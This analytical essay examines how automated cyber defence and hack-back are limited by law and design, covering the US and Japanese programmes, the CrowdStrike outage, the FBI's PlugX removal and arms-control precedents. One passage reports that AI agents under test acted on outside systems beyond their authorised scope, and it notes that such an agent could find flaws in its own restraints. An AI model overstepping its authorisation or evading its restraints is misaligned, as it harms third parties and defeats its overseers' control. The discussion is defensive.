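Most of the computers under attack belong to companies, for which domestic law matters more than the law of countermeasures. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authority, with no general exception for victims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permitted certain defensive measures, but not those that substantially harm other people's systems. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) describes the two statutes as a hard line against private offensive operations, including retaliatory malware and floods of traffic aimed at an attacker's servers. A company that lets its software send commands to an attacking computer would cross that line, even if it had identified the attacker correctly.

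Critics have objected to the ban for years because private firms own most of the infrastructure that attackers target. Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill in 2017, and again in 2019, that would have given victims a defence to prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify him or disrupt the attack, provided they told the FBI first. Congress never passed the bill. Others have proposed reviving letters of marque, the commissions under which private ships once attacked a government's enemies.

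On 12 August 2026, President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted American companies carry out surveillance and disruption against foreign criminal groups (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). The companies act on the government's behalf and under its supervision, so the programme does not give them a right to hack back on their own. One official from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security must coordinate, review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before it begins. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force.

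If a company finds that it has exceeded its instructions, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this at once. The government may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The legal protection for companies is uncertain. The anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies, and Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* infers that the administration intends this exemption to cover the companies. ComplexDiscovery notes that the exemption does not expressly mention private parties and that no court has tested the argument. Mondaq adds that the memorandum does not protect companies from civil claims. The memorandum also can't change foreign law, so an engineer who acts with Washington's written approval may still be committing a crime in the country where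 the server is.

The memorandum is also in tension with the international rules. Officials must presume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence establishes otherwise, which makes domestic approval easier. But countermeasures require a responsible state, so the weaker the group's ties to a government, the harder they are to justify. The United States would then have to argue that the host state had failed in a duty of its own, plead necessity, or deny that the operation breached sovereignty.

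### Who can order an American operation

Outside this programme, the president and those he delegates to still decide on offensive operations. A 2018 statute confirms that the defence secretary may conduct military cyber operations, including secret ones short of war, when appropriately authorised. In the same year Trump signed a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which reportedly let the secretary approve some operations without asking the White House each time. The Biden administration revised it in 2022. Outsiders can't tell which delegations are in force in 2026, or whether any of them lets software strike without an officer's order. Edward Snowden alleged that a programme called MonsterMind allowed this.

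The political direction is clearer than the law. Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy Trump signed in May includes offensive cyber operations among its responses to terrorism. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't settle when an automatic response to a cyberattack is allowed.

The August memorandum is unusual because it makes an approval rule public. It also directs the programme's coordinating centre to use automation wherever appropriate to streamline the work. Software may presumably draft proposals and check targets against other agencies' lists, but it cannot replace the two signatures. The officials had until 11 October to write operating procedures, and part of the workflow follows a classified annex.

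### Japan's independent commission

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025, and the powers to neutralise hostile servers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the bill, specially designated police officers may enter a computer involved in an attack and neutralise the threat when they must act immediately to prevent serious harm. If the computer is abroad, they first consult the foreign minister, which provides a chance to consider what international law permits. The prime minister may bring in the Self-Defense Forces for sophisticated foreign attacks on the government or critical infrastructure.

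An independent commission, headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, gives final permission. In emergencies, officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. How strict the system is will depend on how often they do that. If nearly every case counts as an emergency, the commission will mostly review actions already taken. Even in an emergency, a designated officer makes the decision, so the emergency route doesn't clearly authorise a program to respond by itself.

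Japan's law does automate the filtering of communications data. Software will pass officials only material related to attacks, to limit the intrusion into the constitutionally protected secrecy of communications. Those powers start later, on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Private firms gain no right to break into servers and are still subject to Japan's general ban on unauthorised access, which Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists among the current laws.

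### The case for faster authority

Getting two signatures or a judge's permission takes time that attackers can use. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* argues that the American programme could process proposals more efficiently than the existing patchwork of narrow court approvals. The White House has justified the programme by citing losses from cybercrime, which American consumers reported to be more than $20.8 billion in 2025.

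Speed matters most when an attacker has copied stolen files to a temporary server. If the attacker moves the files after 30 minutes and officials take two hours to approve deleting them, the approval will always come too late. Blocking doesn't help, because the files have already left the victim's network. The victim also can't block some floods of traffic, because they fill its connection before its own equipment can filter anything, although its internet provider can often filter them upstream.

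The usual reply is that approval is seldom the slowest step. Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* describes one campaign that lasted more than five years and took the United States more than two years to detect and respond to. Approving the response two hours sooner would have changed little. Recorded Future expects Japan to be limited mainly by how quickly it can connect signs of an attack, not by permission to act. The company sells threat intelligence, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion also fits the difficulty of attributing attacks. Where speed is essential, most of the benefit comes from action inside the defender's own network, which the law already lets software take immediately.

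I find this reply convincing for attackers nobody has seen before, but less so for known ones. Officials could spend two weeks investigating a criminal group's servers, then approve a rule that covers twelve named machines, permits one reversible command and expires after seven days. They would settle attribution, proportionality and the position of the host state beforehand, and the program could then act within a second if any of the twelve machines received stolen files. The public text of the American memorandum seems to leave room for such an approval, because it requires a written decision before action but doesn't set how precisely the targets must be identified. The approval would need to expire quickly because criminals soon abandon rented servers, and by the eighth day the hosting company may have rented the same machine to an unrelated customer.

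## How automated cyber response is limited in practice

A rule that covers twelve named servers and expires after a week may be narrow enough for a lawyer to approve. Developers must still build the software so that it can't act on any other server or keep running after the rule expires. Most defensive software never acts outside its owner's network and needs no such approval, but it can do a great deal of damage inside that network.

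### From writing a log to disabling a server

Defensive actions differ in whose systems they affect and how easy they are to undo. Automatic firewalls, virus defences and anomaly detection are already routine, according to Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a legal study for the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. She adds that developers are now working on software that isolates an attacked machine and then restores it. The table shows roughly who decides what, though organisations differ.

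| Action | What it affects | How to undo it | What software commonly does alone | Where a person or court must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The defender's own records | Delete the records | Almost all of it | Recording that privacy law restricts |
| Block | Traffic entering or leaving the network | Remove the rule | Stops known hostile addresses and files | Cutting off a major supplier or customer |
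| Isolate | One of the defender's machines | Reconnect it | Disconnects office laptops | Disconnecting medical or industrial equipment |
| Patch | Programs on the defender's machines | Reinstall the old version, if the machine still starts | Installs routine updates from the vendor | Changing critical systems or installing newly written code |
| Mislead | An intruder, through a decoy | Switch off the decoy | Diverts suspicious traffic to the decoy | Anything that makes the intruder's own computer act |
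| Disable an outside server | Somebody else's computer | Sometimes impossible | Very little, on the public evidence | A court warrant or government authorisation |

The order is not strict, since misleading an intruder reaches further than patching but is usually easier to undo. The consequences also depend as much on the machine as on the action. If software disconnects an accountant's laptop by mistake, she loses an hour of work, but if it disconnects the computer that controls a chemical plant's valves, the operators may be unable to monitor a dangerous process.

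An intruder who takes over a decoy can use it to attack other people. *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space*, a 2016 academic survey, recommends that operators watch the traffic leaving a decoy, cap its rate and block suspicious connections. Without these controls, someone investigating such an attack may identify the defender's decoy as its source.

Armies have the best argument for letting software act alone, because a vehicle or radio network in combat may come under cyberattack when no specialist is within reach. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), which describes a NATO design for defensive software agents, predicts that a command network without them would not survive an encounter with a determined and sophisticated enemy. The agents would detect an attack, choose a response and carry it out, working with people when ordered to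 or when they need help. The argument is persuasive for the vehicle's own computers, where delay could be fatal and the army owns any equipment the software damages, but it gives much less support to acting on computers that belong to others.

### Limits on a program that acts on many machines

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 computers and a program that disconnects any computer that suddenly starts encrypting files, which is a sign of ransomware. If the IT department installs new backup software that also encrypts files, the program could disconnect every computer in the hospital unless it has further limits.

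A list of permitted systems would confine the program to, for example, 1,500 office computers. This is safer than a list of forbidden systems because the program would not be allowed to act on a new ventilator until someone permitted it.

The hospital could also require a person's approval before the program disconnects more than 20 machines in ten minutes. The backup mistake would then disconnect only 20 computers. But if real ransomware reached 100 machines in those ten minutes, 80 of them would stay connected and go on infecting others. No single cap suits both cases. The hospital might set a higher cap for laptops than for servers, and page an engineer as soon as the program reaches either.

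Staged release limits how quickly a change to the rule itself reaches every computer. A new version goes to 20 computers first, then to 200, then to the rest, with a pause between stages to check for problems. Each pause has to be long enough for problems to appear. An hour in the afternoon won't reveal that the new version interferes with backups that run at night.

Automatic expiry suits some actions better than others. A block on an outside address should lapse after a day or so unless someone renews it, because addresses get reassigned. An isolated computer should not reconnect itself just because time has passed, because an intruder could then regain access by waiting.

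Rolling back an automated response takes preparation. If isolation cuts every connection, technicians have to walk to each machine to restore it, so the program should leave one narrow management channel open. It also needs a log of which version acted, what it detected and what it changed, with a copy that neither the program nor an intruder can alter. The log doesn't prevent a wrong action, but staff can't reverse 1,500 changes without knowing what they were. Rollback restores settings, but it can't undo the effects of the disruption, such as a patient's missed appointment.

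### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file of detection data, which customers' machines loaded automatically. Windows crashed, restarted and crashed again. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, and the failure disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

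No attacker was involved. The file changed what Falcon looked for, so it was an update to a delegated rule, and it went out through the same channel that an urgent defence against an attack would use.

CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. A component that checks content updates before release should have caught the error in the file, but TechTarget explains that the checker was also flawed and passed it. Part of the cause was a mismatch in the number of input fields. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The people involved in the release trusted a tool to find the mistake, much as targeting staff at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to flag old intelligence.

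CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, but this didn't help millions of machines, because a computer that can't finish starting up can't download a correction. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was close to normal after ten days.

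Staged release would have helped far more than a faster rollback. If the file had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have failed, which would still have been serious for any hospital affected. It would also have been easy to automate a check that halts the release when sensors stop reporting minutes after an update.

Staging delays protection for some customers when an attack is already under way. With four stages an hour apart, the last group is protected three hours after the first. A vendor could shorten the stages in an emergency, but skipping the first stage saves only minutes and removes the check most likely to catch a crash.

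### What the AI Cyber Challenge showed about automatic repair

CrowdStrike's file specified what a program should look for. Software can now also write repairs for flaws it finds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in a two-year contest and announced the results in August 2025. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

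The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real open-source software for the final. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. Early news reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws and later corrected it. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and the cost per task was about $152.

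These results are strong, but they combine the output of seven systems, and a defender who ran only one would presumably have found and fixed less. The final also took place in what Axios describes as a sandboxed, manufactured environment, where a bad patch could lose points but couldn't disrupt a hospital's operations. However, the contestants used models available by mid-2025, and systems built on later models would probably do better.

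The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, CyberScoop reports. With the planted flaws, the teams did about equally well in both languages. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that success on planted flaws carries over to real ones. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest, describes both the teams' technical advances and the limitations that remain.

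DARPA passed the real flaws found in its contest to the software's maintainers. That seems the right division of labour for now, because a patch can fix one flaw and break something else. The contest measured how well systems write patches, not whether an organisation should install them without review. Some of the patches were one line long, which a maintainer can check in minutes. One ran to more than 300 lines, and reviewing it properly could easily take longer than the software took to write it.

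If attackers are already using a flaw, waiting for a person to review the patch may be riskier than installing it unreviewed. A defender could then install the patch immediately on a few replaceable servers, keep the old version ready to restore, and require a person's approval before patching the rest.

Software that finds flaws in its owner's programs can also find them in an opponent's. Mayhem, which won an earlier DARPA contest in 2016, could do both. Stroppa describes the prototype as meant to stop intrusions, trace their source and exploit weaknesses in the system behind them. The technical step from repair to counter-attack may therefore be short, and the main limit on a program is the set of actions its owner has permitted.

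### MonsterMind

The best-known plan for an automatic counter-attack is MonsterMind, though outsiders know very little about it. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, described the programme in an interview published by *Wired* in August 2014. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, it would search internet traffic for patterns that indicate the start of a foreign cyberattack, and could counter-attack without human involvement.

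That account cites interviews with Snowden and says the programme was still in development. *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, an AFP story in SecurityWeek, attributes the disclosure to a leaked document. A document would be better evidence than Snowden's recollection, but neither story reproduces one. The NSA declined to discuss the specifics. It is therefore unknown whether the agency finished MonsterMind, used it or dropped it, or how it would have fired back.

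Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its source. Someone in China might make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected on privacy grounds, because the programme would have to examine virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad to recognise hostile traffic.

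In 2001, the policy paper *Internet Attacks* listed problems with military hacking back, including the difficulty of identifying an attacker, unforeseen technical effects, and the need for clearance from countries whose routers the counterattack would pass through. Snowden gave an example of an unforeseen effect when he said the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack into it in 2012, temporarily crippling the country's internet access. If his account is right, even an attempt only to gain access can break equipment, and an automated response to an unfamiliar server would carry the same risk with no operator there to notice.

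### Removing PlugX under a warrant

American courts have allowed the FBI to act on thousands of private computers without asking their owners first. One such operation removed a version of PlugX, a program that lets intruders control a computer and steal its files. The FBI attributes that version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group it says the Chinese government paid.

Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the server controlling the infected machines in September 2023, and that French police had taken it over by July 2024. The FBI tested PlugX's built-in self-delete command and concluded that it did not affect legitimate files or send back their contents.

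On 28 August 2024 a court issued the first warrant. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, filed in December for the ninth, explains how the removal worked:

1. An infected computer contacted the server, as PlugX had programmed it to do.
2. The server asked the computer for its internet address.
3. If the address was American, the server sent the command to delete PlugX.
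4. PlugX erased its files and the settings that restarted it, stopped running and removed itself.
5. The FBI counted the computers that received the command each day.

Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI had to apply again to continue. The last one expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department. Owners learned of it afterwards through their internet providers and public notices, because early publicity might have led the hackers to change the malware.

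The judge approved a description of the computers, one permitted command and a time limit, rather than each computer individually. The commands could then go out at any hour. In effect, the court authorised a delegated decision rule. The rule had a list of permitted systems, an automatic expiry date and a daily log, but no cap on the number of machines appears in the affidavit.

Snowden's objection applies here as well, since all of those computers belonged to victims. The operation addressed it by doing almost nothing to them. Only a machine running PlugX would execute the command, so a wrong guess about who was behind the infection could not have harmed a healthy computer. MonsterMind, by contrast, would have had to infer its target from traffic that an attacker can disguise, as Snowden described it.

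The affidavit says the command will affect only computers in the United States, but also notes that an internet address reveals a machine's location only "within limits". A laptop in Toronto that connects through a company network in Chicago could appear to be in the United States. That error hardly matters for a command this harmless, but a more destructive command that reached a computer abroad would be subject to the legal conditions for acting there.

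Other operations have kept to similarly small changes. According to an affidavit published by the Justice Department (2021), the FBI sought permission in 2021 to uninstall web shells, programs that intruders use to get back in, from private email servers. In 2024 it made reversible changes to the firewall rules of hijacked routers, according to BleepingComputer. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset the settings of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence was using to intercept traffic. Owners can reverse that change with the reset button.

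Warrants are slow, however. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first PlugX deletion warrant. That delay was tolerable for an infection that had been on some computers for years, but it would be too long to stop an attacker who is copying files now. Removing malware also doesn't always prevent another intrusion. After an operation against the Russian botnet Cyclops Blink, the Justice Department warned that victims still had to fix the flaw the intruders had used.

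### When an instruction is the only limit

Unlike the PlugX command, which could do only one thing, an AI agent that defends a network can choose among many actions. A written instruction from its owner, such as "act only on the listed servers", may not be enough to limit it. In 2026 OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic, in a disclosure on 30 July, each reported that AI agents under test had acted on outside organisations' systems beyond their authorised scope.

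Those tests show that an instruction alone can't be relied on to limit an agent, because it works only as long as the agent interprets it as its author meant and puts it ahead of finishing the task. The tests were of AI models rather than a defensive product, so they don't show how often such a product would violate its instructions.

A more robust design puts the limits in a separate program that the agent can't edit. In the hospital, the agent would request that a computer be isolated, and the separate program would check the list, the cap and the expiry date before carrying out the request. The agent would not have the passwords for the machines. It would also have no network route to outside servers, so a request to disable one would fail even if it passed every other check.

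This arrangement can fail too. The separate program checks whether an action is permitted but doesn't assess whether it is sensible, so an agent could still isolate 20 healthy computers. Someone may also configure the network wrongly and leave a route open. An agent built to find flaws in software is more likely than most programs to find one in its own restraints, so testers should test the barriers with an agent at least as capable as the one they plan to deploy. Where a fixed command is enough, as it was with PlugX, there is little reason to use an agent.

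## How far older arms rules and nuclear practice are a guide

The command that deleted PlugX was safe largely because it could do only one thing. Governments tried a similar approach at sea in 1907, when they agreed that drifting mines must become harmless within an hour. They later wrote rules for landmines and lasers, and nuclear planners have argued since the 1950s about what should happen if nobody can reach the president. All sides in the dispute over autonomous weapons cite these precedents. How well a precedent fits depends on whether outsiders can inspect the limit on the weapon, whether the owner can change that limit with an update, how useful the weapon is, how many actors have it, and how long people have to decide.

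### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, so it carries out a delegated rule with a single condition. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

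The hour starts when control ends, which may be later than the moment the mine enters the water. The convention does not define control, which mattered little when crews usually had no further influence on a mine after dropping it overboard. The missing definition would matter a great deal for a drone, because its operator can lose and regain control several times in one flight.

The one-hour limit on unanchored mines came out of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports damaged merchant ships during and after the fighting. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarises a workshop of legal experts, describes the convention as a compromise. The dominant naval powers wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while emerging navies wanted to keep them for blockades and for hampering a pursuer. An hour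 gave a fleeing warship time to escape and protected ships that passed later. The limit therefore did little to reduce the mines' military usefulness, because a mine dropped in front of a pursuing ship would either work within the hour or fail.

The convention is much weaker where a limit would have hampered navies more. Navies that lay anchored mines need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, and may delay announcing the danger zones until military needs permit. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applies only if every belligerent is a party. *International Law on Naval Mines* (Plotnikov, 2025) points out that Russia never joined. On a strict reading, the convention therefore bound none of the belligerents in the First World War.

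In the First World War, German submarines mined the English coast mainly with moored contact mines, and Britain had to sweep almost continuously to keep its ports open. Drifting mines appeared only occasionally, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925). This is weak evidence that the one-hour rule worked, since a navy that wants to close a port has good reason to prefer mines that stay put. Levie concluded in *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972) that the mining campaigns of both world wars showed the 1907 rules were insufficient. Navies had also acquired influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure, while the convention covers only contact mines.

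Lawyers have since tried to fill these gaps with customary law. The Chatham House summary treats the convention as customary law that binds all states. Plotnikov doubts this because only 28 states have ratified it, but finds that its rules express the principles of distinction and precaution, which certainly do bind everyone. The military manuals he examined either apply the rules to every kind of mine or leave the question open. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, lists a broader principle, derived from the convention and custom, that a belligerent must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. Lawyers could apply that principle to a loitering munition with almost no change in wording.

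These rules were tested in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reports that, according to American officials, Iran used small boats to lay mines there early in the war, apparently without mapping them, and some had drifted. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) puts the number of mines at about 80, though Iran has not confirmed the number or their positions. About 25 ships a day passed through the strait in late June, down from about 125 before the war.

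The account of careless laying comes from Iran's enemy. If it is accurate, Iran broke the duties to take precautions and to announce danger zones, and it could not remove mines whose positions it did not know. The types that Chatham House names, the Maham 3 and Maham 7, are generally known as influence mines, so the 1907 text may not cover them. A ship's captain also could not have told from the surface whether a mine would switch itself off, because checking that requires recovering the mine.

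### Landmines that switch themselves off

For land mines, states expressed the time limit as a maximum failure rate. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), an amended protocol to the CCW, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

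If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. If self-destruction fails in all 1,000, the backup may fail in only one of every 100 of them. The backup is typically a battery that runs down, so it needs no sensor or radio link, and nobody can extend its life by sending new software. The calculation assumes that the two mechanisms fail for different reasons, but one bad batch of circuit boards could disable both and leave hundreds of working mines in a field.

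Hand-laid mines must meet the same figures unless they are in a marked area that troops monitor and fence off from civilians. An army need not maintain the fence if an enemy attack makes that impossible. Mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc may be used for up to 72 hours without a marked and fenced perimeter if they are next to the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

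These exceptions help explain why military powers accepted the text. An army that scatters mines to hold up an advance usually wants them gone within weeks, before its own troops cross the same ground. States could also put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus cited that clause in a March 2004 declaration, recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' official status list, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

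The protocol's parties submit annual reports and consult one another, but it set up no inspectorate. Outsiders can still use physical evidence to check whether the limit was met. One live mine after five months would not prove a breach, because the protocol allows one in a thousand, but 50 live mines in a field of 5,000 would. Newer mines must also be marked with their country of origin, month of production and a serial or lot number, so a deminer can trace a faulty batch.

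Investigators cannot check a software limit on a recovered munition unless engineers build in a way to do so. The munition could carry a sealed record of its software version and time limit, but investigators would still need to know that the record matched what the program did.

### The case for mines as a close parallel

Some lawyers think mines are the best model available for autonomous weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, bases the comparison on the fact that both can select and kill without further human input once activated. An anti-tank mine even discriminates crudely between targets, because it explodes only under a heavy vehicle. A commander limits both weapons in advance, by choosing where to place a mine or by assigning an autonomous weapon an area and a mission. Whether either weapon is acceptable depends on technical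 details that a rule can specify.

An anti-tank mine's operating envelope has one target type (anything heavy enough), an area as wide as the mine, a cap of one explosion and, in the protocol's best case, a time limit. The drafters could do little about recognition, because a pressure plate cannot distinguish a loaded farm lorry from a tank, so they concentrated on place and time. The same approach makes sense for a weapon whose recognition software nobody fully trusts.

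The Yale comment proposes an international instrument modelled on the amended protocol, with rules on where commanders may use these weapons and minimum technical standards for sensors and shut-off functions. It favours regulation over a ban partly because states that refused to ban landmines had generally complied with the protocol's milder rules. That judgement dates from 2015, and investigators have since documented Russian use of anti-personnel mines in Ukraine on a very large scale. Some of that use is hard to reconcile with the protocol, which Russia has accepted.

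Plotnikov extends the parallel to the sea, imagining a drone that waits near an enemy coast and attacks any vessel that its software matches to a warship's characteristics. The drone would still be dangerous after the war ended, and the closest existing rule is the duty to remove mines under the 1907 convention. The ICRC has also drawn on mine law in its proposal to ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence.

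The Yale comment sets out several limits to the comparison with landmines. A landmine can kill decades after a war, while designers can track an autonomous weapon and switch it off remotely. Autonomous weapons may also learn to tell civilians from soldiers, which no mine can do. Remote shutdown may not work at a front where signals are jammed. A drone whose battery runs out in an hour does not need it, although its warhead may remain dangerous.

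Movement is a more important difference. Warning signs and fences work for a mine because it stays in one small area, but nobody can fence off the area when a munition searches 50 square kilometres. The protocol's rules on time and record-keeping therefore carry over better than its rules on marking. Its failure rates carry over only in part, because a manufacturer can test 3,000 identical batteries, whereas software that works in 3,000 trials may still fail in the next village.

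### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners have preferred a different CCW precedent, Protocol IV of 1995, because it stopped a weapon before any army used it. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the lasers have other combat uses. It doesn't ban lasers that guide bombs or measure distance, even if they blind someone by accident.

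A ban on blinding lasers did not look likely at first. Sweden proposed banning anti-personnel lasers twice in 1988 without success, according to a legal memorandum republished by the ICRC. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* also gives weight to the military argument that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle, so rich armies could expect to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most before facing the same weapon themselves.

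States negotiating the protocol on blinding laser weapons disagreed about whether existing law was enough, as they do now about autonomous weapons. India believed that the law already prohibited intentional blinding, and treated this as a reason to support the protocol. Sweden argued in 1994 that a general principle is not enough when someone needs a definite answer about a particular weapon. A government can therefore support a new treaty on autonomous weapons without conceding that existing law permits them.

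Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no party had violated the ban on these lasers and no state had used one in armed conflict. She thinks the reasons the ban succeeded make it a poor guide for autonomous weapons. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they gave up little, because dazzlers that blind temporarily can often do the same job. Crootof combined her own study with one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that favour a ban, such as an ineffective weapon, a clear scope and detectable violations. Autonomous weapons meet only one of them, an active campaign for a ban.

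The revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons may make a ban more urgent, as Human Rights Watch argues, but urgency does not make states more willing to give up a weapon they value. The argument that states accept limits more readily when rivals can make cheap copies of a weapon applies better to drones. An army that expects its enemies to have the same drones within two years gains less from unrestricted use than one that expects a long monopoly. But armies already use drones heavily, so limits would require each side to give up something it has.

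The wording of the laser ban is also hard to copy, because it depends on what the designers intended. A laser built to blind differs from a rangefinder in power and optics, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself may be the same machine with a different setting. The Geneva expert group's description, which is based on what a weapon can do, avoids this problem but covers many closely supervised weapons.

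A treaty that names a technology also risks becoming outdated. A critic at Just Security objected that the laser ban assumed blindness was incurable, which may change as medicine advances. A treaty that named today's image classifiers could become outdated much sooner.

### The Ottawa treaty and the states that left it

Many governments and campaigners thought the amended mines protocol far too weak, and in 1997 they agreed a complete ban outside the CCW, the Ottawa Convention. It prohibits its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it can ask for longer to clear the land. The preamble, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes weapons that "kill or maim hundreds of people every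 week", mostly civilians.

More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Convention and destroyed over 50 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Compliance is easier to check than for most weapons because mines cause craters and injuries, live ones remain in the ground, and a warehouse of them is hard to hide from a state's own soldiers. Even so, the convention has no standing inspectors, though its parties can ask one another for explanations and vote to send a fact-finding mission.

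In 2025, Russia's neighbours began to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect six months later. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave in the same way, because a party that is fighting when its six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for.

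The five states that left make up about 3% of the membership, but they are five of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia. Only Norway stayed. The ban lost support where anti-personnel mines seemed most useful. This is a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons, which are likely to have greater military value and to matter to more states.

The episode also provides an argument for milder rules. All five states still belong to the amended CCW protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they lay outside a fenced area must meet the 30-day and 120-day figures. The Yale comment acknowledges the counter-argument that an absolute ban can create a stigma that strengthens such milder rules. Both effects may be real, in which case the protocol's figures may come under more pressure as the stigma fades.

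Leaving the landmine ban takes time, both because the treaty requires six months' notice and because a state has to rebuild its stock of mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012, and it needs factories and money to replace them, which its neighbours can see it doing. If a treaty confined a drone to attacking vehicles, its owner might need only a new target list to make it attack people. A six-month notice period would not protect anyone if the owner already had the software for the forbidden mode.

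### Always and never

Nuclear forces are the other comparison, because their planners have long worked on keeping weapons from acting by themselves. Commanders want a nuclear weapon always to work when the proper authority orders it and never to work otherwise. A measure that helps with one requirement often harms the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. A second lock makes theft or a rogue launch less likely, but it adds another part that can fail during a war.

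In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks, called permissive action links, block the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, so a soldier can have the bomb without being able to use it. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

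A lock on a weapon prevents misuse only if its codes are handled properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delay than about misuse. The Air Force has denied this. Examining the lock could not have resolved the dispute, which is about how the Air Force handled the code.

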